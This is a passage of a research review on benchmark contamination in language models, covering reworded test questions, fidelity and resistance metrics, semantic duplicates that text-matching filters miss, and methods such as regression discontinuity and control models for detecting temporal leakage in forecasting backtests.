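Early evidence suggested that a model still benefits from having seen a question when the wording differs. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) trained models on reworded questions from MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, and the models reached GPT-4's level on all three benchmarks.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, compared reworded questions with exact copies. They made clean versions of three small open models by training them on a mix that included GSM8K training problems. They then trained one copy of each model on 660 GSM8K test questions and another on test questions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had reworded without changing the numbers or answers. Every model answered all 1,319 original test questions 50 times.

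The table shows how far each contaminated model's chance of solving a question was from the clean model's. The figures are weighted averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Trained on exact questions | Trained on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.326 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.315 | 0.221 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.213 | 0.191 |

Training on reworded questions changed the results 70% to 89% as much as training on exact copies did. This probably overstates how much of the benefit survives, because the measure counts changes in either direction and any extra training changes some answers. Giving the clean models the same amount of extra training without test questions would have shown the size of the overstatement.

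*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about pictures. Training on paraphrased questions inflated their scores on the original test, although the pictures could have cued the answers.

In these experiments, the models were trained on reworded questions and tested on the originals. Evaluators usually face the opposite situation, where the original questions have leaked and the test uses reworded versions.

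### Fidelity and resistance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a contaminated benchmark, using 10 models and 5 benchmarks. They first had to decide what counts as success. A contaminated model's score should fall on the updated questions, but nobody can say how far without knowing the score it would have had without contamination. Even if the two scores match, the model may be getting different questions right than a clean model would.

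Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question. Let *M* be a clean model, *D* the original benchmark and *D*ˢ the updated one, and let *M*ᴰ be the same model after training on *D*. *R*(*M*, *D*) is a list with a 1 for each question the model gets right and a 0 for each one it gets wrong. *H* is the share of positions at which two such lists differ. Then:

Fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*ˢ))

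Resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*ˢ), *R*(*M*ᴰ, *D*ˢ))

Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model's result stays the same after the update. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. An invented example with five questions shows why totals can mislead.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
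| Clean model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, updated questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, updated questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

The first two rows differ on questions 2 and 5, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The last two differ on questions 1 and 4, so resistance is also 0.6. The contaminated model solved neither of the questions that the clean model originally solved, even though the update would look like a complete success from the scores alone.

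A useful update needs both fidelity and resistance to contamination. Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance. Replacing GSM8K with a history test would probably give high resistance, but the new test would no longer measure arithmetic.

### Twenty ways to update a benchmark

Sun and colleagues kept 10 of 14 models, those that showed no sign of contamination on three detection tests. For "mild" contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark into 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained each model on the mixture once. For "intensive" contamination, they trained each model three times on the benchmark alone. They then used GPT-4o to update the questions in 20 ways. Sixteen kept the meaning, for example by using synonyms, adding typos, translating the text or reordering the answer options. The other four produced new questions on related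 material.

None of the 16 meaning-preserving updates significantly improved resistance over the unchanged version on every benchmark where it was tried. One of the heaviest, MPA, adds context and extra wrong options, rewords everything and reorders the options. On MMLU with mild contamination, it raised resistance from 0.882 to 0.901, so contamination changed 9.9% of the results instead of 11.8%. But its fidelity was only 0.686, so the update itself changed 31.4% of the clean models' results.

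Some updates changed the question. MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. But fidelity can also be low when the question stays the same. Reordering the options alone changed 18.6% of the clean models' results on MMLU. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing can raise or lower a model's performance, which is consistent with Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' finding that models are sensitive to the wording of addition problems.

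Resistance scores also include changes unrelated to memorised answers. On the unchanged GSM8K, mild contamination changed 25.2% of the results but raised the average score by only 11.5 points, so about 18% of the results must have gone from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong. Memorisation doesn't explain the changes from right to wrong, so even a perfect update would probably have a resistance below 1. This noise and the small number of models could hide modest improvements.

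The clearest test of memory was RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and events. Clean models could rarely have known the answers, so nearly all the changes should be gains from contamination. These are the results with mild contamination:

| Version of RepliQA | Results changed by contamination |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.1% |
| Synonyms swapped in | 22.7% |
| New sentence structure, synonyms, and translation to Chinese and back | 19.0% |
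| Translated into Chinese | 3.4% |

Rewording the questions in English preserved about two-thirds or more of the benefit of having seen them, but translating them into Chinese left very little of it. The translated test can't simply replace the original, because it also measures how well a model knows Chinese.

The four updates that changed the meaning of the questions had higher resistance. The team tried them only on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and all four were significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark on both. With mild contamination, their resistance on MMLU ranged from 0.912 to 0.971. This result is the study's best support for the explanation in *Test of Time*, since the updated questions are closer to synthesised ones than to simple paraphrases.

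But their fidelity on MMLU was between 0.655 and 0.696. One update replaced a question about the products of an acid-base reaction with a request to compare that reaction with others of the same type. GPT-4o also wrote a question about the meaning of "morally wrong" whose answer a human expert judged incorrect. An evaluator who uses questions like these has to check them by hand and can't assume they measure what the old ones did.

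### Errors that cancel out

Hou and colleagues found a similar problem with another remedy for contamination, which changes how the model generates its answers but not the questions. Researchers usually judge this remedy by comparing the contaminated model's average score with the clean model's. Suppose the remedy leaves the contaminated model's chance of solving one question 0.3 too high and its chance of solving another 0.3 too low. The errors cancel, so the average is right even though both chances are wrong. Averaging the absolute errors gives 0.3 instead of zero.

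This fixes the cancellation but creates another loophole. The clean Llama 2 model never solved nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions, so a remedy that made the contaminated model fail every question would have zero error on those. That remedy's average error over the whole test was 0.219, which looks better than the 0.379 for the contaminated model with no remedy.

Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them. They average the errors within each group and then across the groups, so that a large group of hopeless questions can't dominate. The resulting measure is SA-PPG, short for "stratified aggregate of per-question probability gaps":

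SA-PPG = (1/*B*) Σ*ᵦ* (1/*n*ᵦ) Σ |Δ(*q*)|

*B* is the number of groups that contain any questions, *n*ᵦ is the number of questions in a group, and Δ(*q*) is the contaminated model's chance of solving question *q* minus the clean model's. The inner sum covers the questions in one group, and the outer sum the groups. By this measure, failing every question scores 0.490, the worst result.

LNE-blocking, a method that some of the same researchers proposed in 2025, looks much less effective under the new measure, SA-PPG. The method estimates how contaminated each question is and suppresses memorised answers accordingly. It reduced Llama 2's gap from 0.319 to 0.024 by the usual measure, but only from 0.326 to 0.293 by SA-PPG.

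Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well such methods restore clean performance. But the size of the overestimate depends on the weighting. LNE-blocking cut the gap by about half, from 0.379 to 0.188, when measured by average error without grouping. The team's new method did best by SA-PPG but still left a gap of 0.191.

The same concern applies to *CoreEval* (2025), which updates datasets with new real-world knowledge. It measures resistance to contamination by how much a model's overall score rises after training on the test set. A small rise could mean that little changed, or that gains on some questions offset losses on others.

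Comparing individual questions requires reliable results for each one. When the clean Llama 2 model answered every question once in two separate runs, its results differed on 19% of them, so even a flawless rewrite tested this way would have a fidelity of only about 0.81. With 50 answers per question in each run, the average difference in the solving rate fell to 0.041. Sun and colleagues avoid this sampling noise on multiple-choice tests by taking the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

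### Duplicates already in the training data

A model may also have trained unintentionally on reworded versions of a benchmark's problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these semantic duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to check whether two lists have an element in common. Its duplicate in the training data is to list all the elements they share.

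The team searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether the training items closest to each test problem were duplicates, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the apparent duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the problems in a Codeforces test set.

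Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. This is reasonable for MBPP, where the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of tasks. For Codeforces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, and the figure rose to 75.9% when the team considered the closest 100 matches. Each additional candidate is another chance for a false match. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates and their errors were independent, a problem with 100 non-duplicate candidates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The team compared the first judge's labels with human labels for 190 pairs across the two benchmarks, which is too few to rule out a 1% error rate.

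The broad definition also matters because 63.2% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs had different problem statements but used the same algorithm. Only 15.3% were nearly word for word, and 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language. A model that learned an algorithm from a different problem has arguably learned a skill, and Palavalli and colleagues don't count practice on the same kind of task as contamination. MBPP includes tasks as basic as finding the volume of a sphere, so almost any large collection of code will contain equivalents.

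### Why standard filters miss them

Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by searching for shared text. A typical filter removes a training item if it shares 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named relied on matching text, though Gemini 2.5's developers also mentioned a filter based on meaning without saying how it worked.

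The team then ran several of these filters on the duplicates it had found.

| Filter | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matching runs of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-gram overlap) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates would probably be higher on unfiltered data, because Olmo 3's developers had already removed some of the easy matches. The results still show that passing such a filter is very weak evidence that no reworded versions remain.

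Exact copies of test questions can also get into training data. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the model's developers had reported a score. They have since fixed the error.

### Gains on questions the model never saw

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half of each benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related control benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning in the training examples. If scores rose on the unseen half but not on the control, the team called the result "shallow generalization", meaning that the model had improved on the benchmark but not at the broader skill.

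The table shows accuracy in percent. Ranges cover different kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact: seen / unseen | Semantic: seen / unseen | Control: before → after semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |

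The effect was largest on MuSR's murder mysteries, where accuracy rose by about 20 points whether the duplicates were exact or semantic, and whether or not the model had seen the item. The model seems to have learned how to solve such mysteries rather than remembered the answers. Part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model, since Olmo scored about 4 to 5 points lower when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead of Opus.

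Training on the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo's data barely changed the MuSR score. The team took this as evidence that the gain requires duplicates, but they had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in that data. A better comparison would use newly written mysteries that duplicate none of the test items, with reasoning by the same teacher. If these raised the score as much as the duplicates did, the gain would come from practicing the task, which doesn't require leaked questions.

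The results on MBPP were different. Exact copies added 16.6 points on seen tasks but only 2.4 on unseen ones, as we would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on seen tasks and 7.2 on unseen ones. The 7.2-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent. Semantic duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, so the model may have become better at Python generally.

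Training on semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic. Paraphrased puzzles raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the seen half and lowered it by 0.7 points on the unseen half. Puzzles that also had shuffled clues and different categories, such as shapes instead of colours, lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Rewording seems to have removed most of the benefit here, unlike in the GSM8K experiment. However, Olmo had already trained on many of these puzzles, so both its starting score and the "unseen" half were contaminated.

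The controls are too weak to establish that the gains are shallow. On TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, Olmo scored 28%, while guessing would score about 24%. A test that hard could easily miss an improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, has science questions instead of logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only control that was both closely related to its benchmark and within Olmo's ability, and Olmo's score on it rose.

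### A more realistic amount of contamination

In the previous experiment, Olmo trained on little except the benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in real training data. For an MBPP task, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second version of the data had exact copies instead, and a third had no duplicates. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data.

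| Model | Mysteries | No duplicates | Exact | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 99.2 | 73.6 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 9.9 to 11.4 points compared with the clean runs. The Olmo result is the least secure, because its 11.4-point gain partly reflects a drop in the clean model's score. After five passes there was no gain, and the clean model then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against the 57.4% score, the final gain is 5 points.

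The rate is also only partly realistic. It comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks have many equivalents online, while the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Each of the 125 mysteries had four duplicates, so the duplicates made up 5% of all the training examples.

### What a comparison across the cutoff could miss

If training on some of a benchmark's questions also helps with the others, it could raise scores on questions from after the cutoff too. The post-cutoff drop would then reflect only the extra benefit on the older questions. This is an inference from these experiments, since Spiesberger and colleagues split the mysteries at random and not by date.

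Suppose the seen mysteries came from before the cutoff and the unseen ones from after it. Semantic duplicates raised Qwen3.5's score by 15.3 points on the seen mysteries and 11.4 points on the unseen ones, so contamination would create a drop of only 3.9 points across the cutoff, about a quarter of the gain on the seen mysteries. The drop would be 3.3 points for Qwen3, which gained 13.2 points on the seen mysteries, and 5.5 points for Olmo, which gained 16.9.

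Exact copies would often be easier to detect. In the MBPP experiment, 14.2 points of the 16.6-point gain would appear as a drop. The calculation also assumes that later questions resemble earlier ones as closely as two random halves of a benchmark resemble each other. If the style or subject changes over time, less of the gain should carry over and the drop should be larger. Questions that a program generates the same way every month are more likely to stay similar, so scores that stay level across the cutoff could include a gain both before and after it.

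## Can scores before and after the cutoff separate leakage from skill?

A before-and-after comparison can miss contamination whose benefit carries over to new questions. It can also show a drop when the model could not have seen any of the answers. Zhang and Stadie's *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* demonstrates this second error on real models, proves that scores alone cannot correct it, and tests two remedies.

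### A drop without any leakage

Backtesting means asking a model to predict events that have already happened, as though from an earlier date. An evaluator might ask, for example, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. Backtests give results at once, but a model with training data from 2024 may draw on a record of the outcome instead of forecasting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that such leaks make it hard to trust claims that models forecast as well as people. According to *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, models still use later knowledge even when evaluators tell them to ignore it.

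Zhang and Stadie took 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The questions resolved between July 2024 and July 2026, and each had a crowd forecast made before the outcome was known. They measured error with the Brier loss, (*P* − *Y*)², where *P* is the probability the model gives to "yes" and *Y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens has a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Subtracting the model's loss from the crowd's gives a score that is positive when the model beats the crowd.

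They then ran the usual check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median date and compared scores on the two halves. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Both halves came after the cutoff, yet an auditor would normally read these gaps as contamination. Only MiniMax-M3 passed the check, with a gap of 0.017.

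MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. They concluded that the gap depends on how much time the questions span, because models have less information about the world at dates further past their cutoffs.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. For four of the five models, the confidence interval in the shorter period still includes a gap of 0.044. Since all five models answered many of the same questions, another explanation is that the crowd may have been harder to beat on the later questions. Neither explanation involves remembering an outcome, so it makes no difference to the auditor which is right.

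The result requires the documented cutoffs to be roughly correct. Zhang and Stadie say that the shrinking gaps support this, but GPT-5's training data could have continued for several months past its documented cutoff of September 2024 and still ended long before March 2026.

### Skill, recency and leakage

A backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the evaluator wants to measure. Recency is a legitimate advantage, since a model with training data up to December 2025 should forecast January 2026 better than summer 2026. Leakage is information about the outcome itself, from text written after the supposed date of the forecast but before the training cutoff. That text doesn't have to contain the question. If the question is whether a recession will happen, a news report about the recession is enough, so most leakage of this kind is derivative contamination.

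Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so a before-and-after comparison mixes them. *Are LLMs Prescient?* provides independent evidence that recency matters. When the models received the news article containing the answer, their accuracy rose to around 90%, but most still did worse on later articles. Having memorised the outcome should help a model little when the article already gives the answer. The study attributes the remaining decline to outdated internal representations.

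The same study shows how poorly the cutoff separates the two effects. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its cutoff and 18.5% a year after it, which looks like what would happen if leakage ended at the cutoff. But on true-or-false questions, its accuracy fell by 5.8% a year before the cutoff and only 2.0% a year after it.

### Why more questions don't help

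Zhang and Stadie describe the problem with one equation:

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

Here *m* is the model's average loss on questions of difficulty *x* that resolve *g* days from the cutoff, with *g* negative before it. The "honest" loss, *m*₀, is the loss the model would have had using only legitimate information, and *L* is the amount by which leakage reduces the loss. *L* is zero after the cutoff and cannot be negative before it. *m*₀ may change over time in any way, because it includes the effect of recency. The inflation, *B*, is the average of *L* over the questions from before the cutoff.

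After the cutoff, *m* equals *m*₀, so the evaluator observes the honest loss. Before the cutoff, the evaluator observes only the difference between *m*₀ and *L*. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Each row below fits those results equally well.

| Honest loss before the cutoff | Inflation | Explanation of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | Recency or easier old questions |
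| 0.20 | 0.05 | Leakage |
| 0.23 | 0.08 | Leakage, partly hidden by harder old questions |

Because a Brier loss cannot exceed 1, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this range is consistent with the scores. Adding more questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but would not narrow the range, because we still could not observe how the model would have scored without leakage.

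The upper limit is unrealistic, since an honest loss of 1 would require the model to be certain and wrong about every question. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25, so an evaluator who assumes the model would have done at least that well can lower the limit to 0.10. The range still starts at zero, so the evaluator cannot conclude from the scores that there was any leakage. Level scores don't rule out leakage either. The gradual curves that Li and colleagues found in *InteractBench*, for instance, could combine leakage on older problems with an opposite change in difficulty.

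A confidence interval for the difference between scores before and after the cutoff may not limit how large the effect of contamination could be. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's predictions had a hit rate of 74.4% for periods it might have trained on and 72.8% for later periods, a difference of 1.6 points with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper warns against concluding that contamination added at most 8.5 points, because the two groups also differed in the number of papers and possibly in the difficulty of the topics.

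The theorem concerns the scores of a single model, so it doesn't refute studies that compare models with different cutoffs. Recency can still cause scores to decline gradually after each model's cutoff, but it would hardly explain the drop for one DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench, which went from solving about 60% of contest problems to almost none within four months.

### How a partial memory raises a score

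A model may remember an outcome only vaguely. To see how much this helps, Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast, *P*₀, towards the outcome:

*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*₀ + *wY*

The weight *w* is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it simply reports the outcome. Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*P*₀ − *Y*), so the leak shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*. Squaring this gives the new loss, (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, where *b*₀ is the honest loss. The inflation on the question is therefore:

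*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leakage, and the event happens. Its loss would be 0.36. If the model extracts half of the leaked signal (*w* = 0.5), its forecast rises to 70% and its loss falls to 0.09. This reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what perfect memory would give. Even *w* = 0.3 gives 51%. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, perfect memory could have reduced the loss by only 0.01. Under these assumptions, leakage matters most on questions that the model would otherwise get badly wrong, so an average contamination rate is a poor measure of how inflated a score is.

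The law applies only to the Brier loss, because the extra benefit comes from squaring the error. For pass-or-fail tests, Zhang and Stadie assume that the model reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w* and otherwise solves the problem without recall with probability *p*₀. The inflation is then *w*(1 − *p*₀). If *p*₀ is 40% and *w* is 50%, the pass rate rises by 30 percentage points to 70%, which is half of the maximum possible increase.

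### What rewriting does to the weight

Zhang and Stadie apply this model to the level scores that Zhang and colleagues found in *Test of Time*. They interpret rewriting a question as lowering *w*, which reduces the inflation but may not remove it. The level scores cannot show how much remains. On a coding test, halving *w* would halve the inflation. With Brier scoring, lowering *w* from 0.5 to 0.25 would remove about 42% of the inflation, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would remove 25%.

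They did not measure *w* for rewritten questions, but it can be estimated from an experiment in *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026). Each of 2,048 coding tasks had four options and a meaningless key, and only a private record linked the key to the right option. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task was therefore exposed for one copy and unexposed for the other, so differences in difficulty can't explain a gap between exposed and unexposed tasks. The table shows how many percentage points exposure added.

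| Model and language | Original task | Reworded | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Unexposed copies scored about 25%, the rate for guessing, so *w* is roughly the gain divided by 75. For Gemma on SQL tasks, *w* was 0.14 for both the original and the reworded tasks and 0.07 for the restructured ones, which had a different database layout. Rewording alone didn't lower *w*, but all three versions depended on the same key, an exact cue that most rewritten questions would lack.

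Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in *Hubble*, where they planted test questions in the training data of models they trained from scratch. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, models that had seen a question in multiple-choice form did worse on its fill-in-the-blank form than on questions they had never seen. This would be a negative *w*, which the formula excludes. Whether rewriting lowers *w* therefore seems to depend on what the model memorised and which cues survive.

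### First remedy: a jump at the cutoff

To estimate inflation, an evaluator needs some information about what the model's loss before the cutoff would have been without leakage. The cutoff is one source of this information, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. Regression discontinuity uses this difference by estimating the trend on each side and measuring any sudden jump at the cutoff.

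In the earlier example, the average loss rose from 0.15 to 0.20. Suppose the trend before the cutoff reaches 0.17 by that date and the trend after it starts at 0.19. The jump of 0.02 is leakage, and the remaining 0.03 of the increase is gradual change. Zhang and Stadie found an average jump of about zero in simulations with strong recency and no leakage.

The method measures leakage only near the cutoff. A model may remember events from two years before the cutoff much better than those from the final month, because people have had longer to write about the earlier events. To estimate the total inflation, an evaluator would have to extend the post-cutoff trend backwards, which works only if they know its shape.

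Several things can also make the jump smaller or less sharp. Text about events just before the cutoff has had little time to get into the training data. Some events after the cutoff are nearly settled beforehand, such as an election with decisive polls. The cutoff date itself is often imprecise. A small jump is therefore weak evidence that there was little leakage.

The most important condition is that nothing else changes at the cutoff. If the question-generation method changes on the same date, the jump in scores includes the effect of that change, even if the cutoff is known precisely.

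### Second remedy: a clean control model

Difference-in-differences uses a second model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. This control model answers the same questions, and the evaluator compares how much each model's loss changes from before the target's cutoff to after it:

*B* = change in the target's loss − change in the control's loss

If the target's loss rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.22, the estimated inflation is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The target's corrected loss before the cutoff is 0.17. The control doesn't have to be as good as the target, because a constant difference between the models cancels. But the estimate is valid only if the two losses would have changed by the same amount without leakage.

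A weak control tends to violate this condition, because a model that makes little use of recent knowledge gets only slightly worse as that knowledge goes out of date. If the control's loss had risen by only 0.01, the estimate would be 0.04, twice the correct value. If the control's forecasts instead deteriorate faster than the target's, the estimate understates leakage.

Zhang and Stadie estimated the inflation in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's scores using two control models. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5, a matched control chosen because its results resembled Qwen's on clean questions, and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak control. The estimate rose as expected, but both confidence intervals include zero and they overlap heavily. A better safeguard is to compare the tested model's trend with the control's on questions that are clean for both, and to repeat the analysis at dates when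 neither model had a cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie also tested a method that needs no control. The evaluator asks each question in several wordings, averages the forecasts, and checks whether the average predicts its own error. Partial recall moves a forecast in the right direction but not far enough, so high forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. The method can only detect leakage, and it misses perfect recall of the outcome because no error remains. On real data, the result changed with how they corrected for the model's overconfidence, so they don't use the method to estimate inflation.

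### Test questions planted in Hubble

Zhang and Stadie first checked these ideas against known contamination by reanalysing the Hubble models. Wei and colleagues had trained these models in pairs on the same web text, but planted test questions in the data for only one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or, in some cases, 256 times. Random assignment matters because questions that spread widely online may also be unusually easy or popular.

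The table shows the gain in average accuracy on four tests for the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

| Copies of each question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The effect of many copies is clear, but the smaller gains are less certain because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5.1 points between the groups of questions. Other factors matter too. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised less when the same copies were part of a larger training set, and that text planted only in the first quarter of training left no memory by the end.

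Training on the planted questions gave Hubble's models little or no help with other questions from the same tests. In the murder mystery experiment described earlier, training on some of the mysteries also improved scores on the rest. The models in that experiment trained on worked reasoning in a late stage of training, while Hubble's saw test questions scattered through ordinary web text. How much contamination raises scores after the cutoff probably depends on such details.

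### Twin models with planted outcomes

Hubble's questions have no dates, so they can't show whether the remedies separate leakage from recency. To test this, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same 95 million tokens of background text. They added news-style documents about forecasting questions that resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes. The other copy received the same documents without the outcomes, so it gained recent knowledge but no leaked answers. The number of documents for each of the 988 questions was 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64, again assigned at random.

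The first twin's advantage rose with the number of documents, from −0.003 with none to about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four. The next table shows what an auditor who didn't know about the planted documents would have found.

| | Twin with outcomes | Twin without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before minus after the cutoff | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.052 | 0.012 |

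Both the simple before-and-after gap and the jump distinguish the twins. Recency is supposed to produce a simple gap that looks like leakage, but the clean twin's gap was almost exactly zero. The documents without outcomes made that twin a better forecaster, lowering its loss by 0.036 on the relevant questions, but didn't produce the misleading drop seen in the leading models. The experiment therefore shows that the jump detects leakage, but not that it raises fewer false alarms than the simple gap.

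The jump was also about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the model to favour "no" in general. This bias raised the loss only slightly before the cutoff, when about 18% of answers were "yes", but by 0.028 after it, when 35.5% were. Contamination therefore widened the gap by lowering the later scores as well as raising the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie advise reading a jump in a real model as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff.

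The *w*(2 − *w*) law had mixed success. When the questions were sorted into five groups by the clean twin's loss, the inflation from 64 documents rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The law's predictions fell within the confidence intervals in seven of ten groups across two doses, but were too high for the hardest questions. But sorting by the clean twin's loss can exaggerate the pattern, because that loss is also used to calculate inflation. When the questions were sorted by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the inflation was 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the least to the most uncertain third, while the law predicted 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127. The twins thus provide little support for the claim that leakage is concentrated on questions that looked hard in advance.

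### Jumps on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench's dated contest problems allow a similar test on commercial models. Zhang and Stadie compared each model's pass rate in the 160 days before and after a given date, then subtracted the same difference for control models tested on the same problems. This removes much of the effect of contests getting harder. They repeated the calculation at several dates, only one of which was the model's own cutoff. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the own cutoff in bold.

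| Model | Oct 2023 | Apr 2024 | May 2024 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2024 | Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **+9.0** | −5.0 | −4.8 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.7 | **+9.5** | +6.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | +12.8 |

Only the two bold results are significant. The estimate of 12.8 is very uncertain because its window extends past the last problems. A clear jump at each model's own cutoff and nowhere else is good evidence of contamination.

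The controls were supposed to have cutoffs later than all the problems, so that their own contamination would not stop partway through the set. One control was DeepSeek-R1, whose cutoff is July 2024 according to Ma and colleagues and October 2023 according to *Test of Time*. If either date is right, DeepSeek-R1's scores may also have dropped after its cutoff, which would make the target's estimate too small. This doesn't affect the GPT-4o result, which was 9.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only control. Claude's result is less secure, because it fell to 7.9 points after an adjustment for problem difficulty, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

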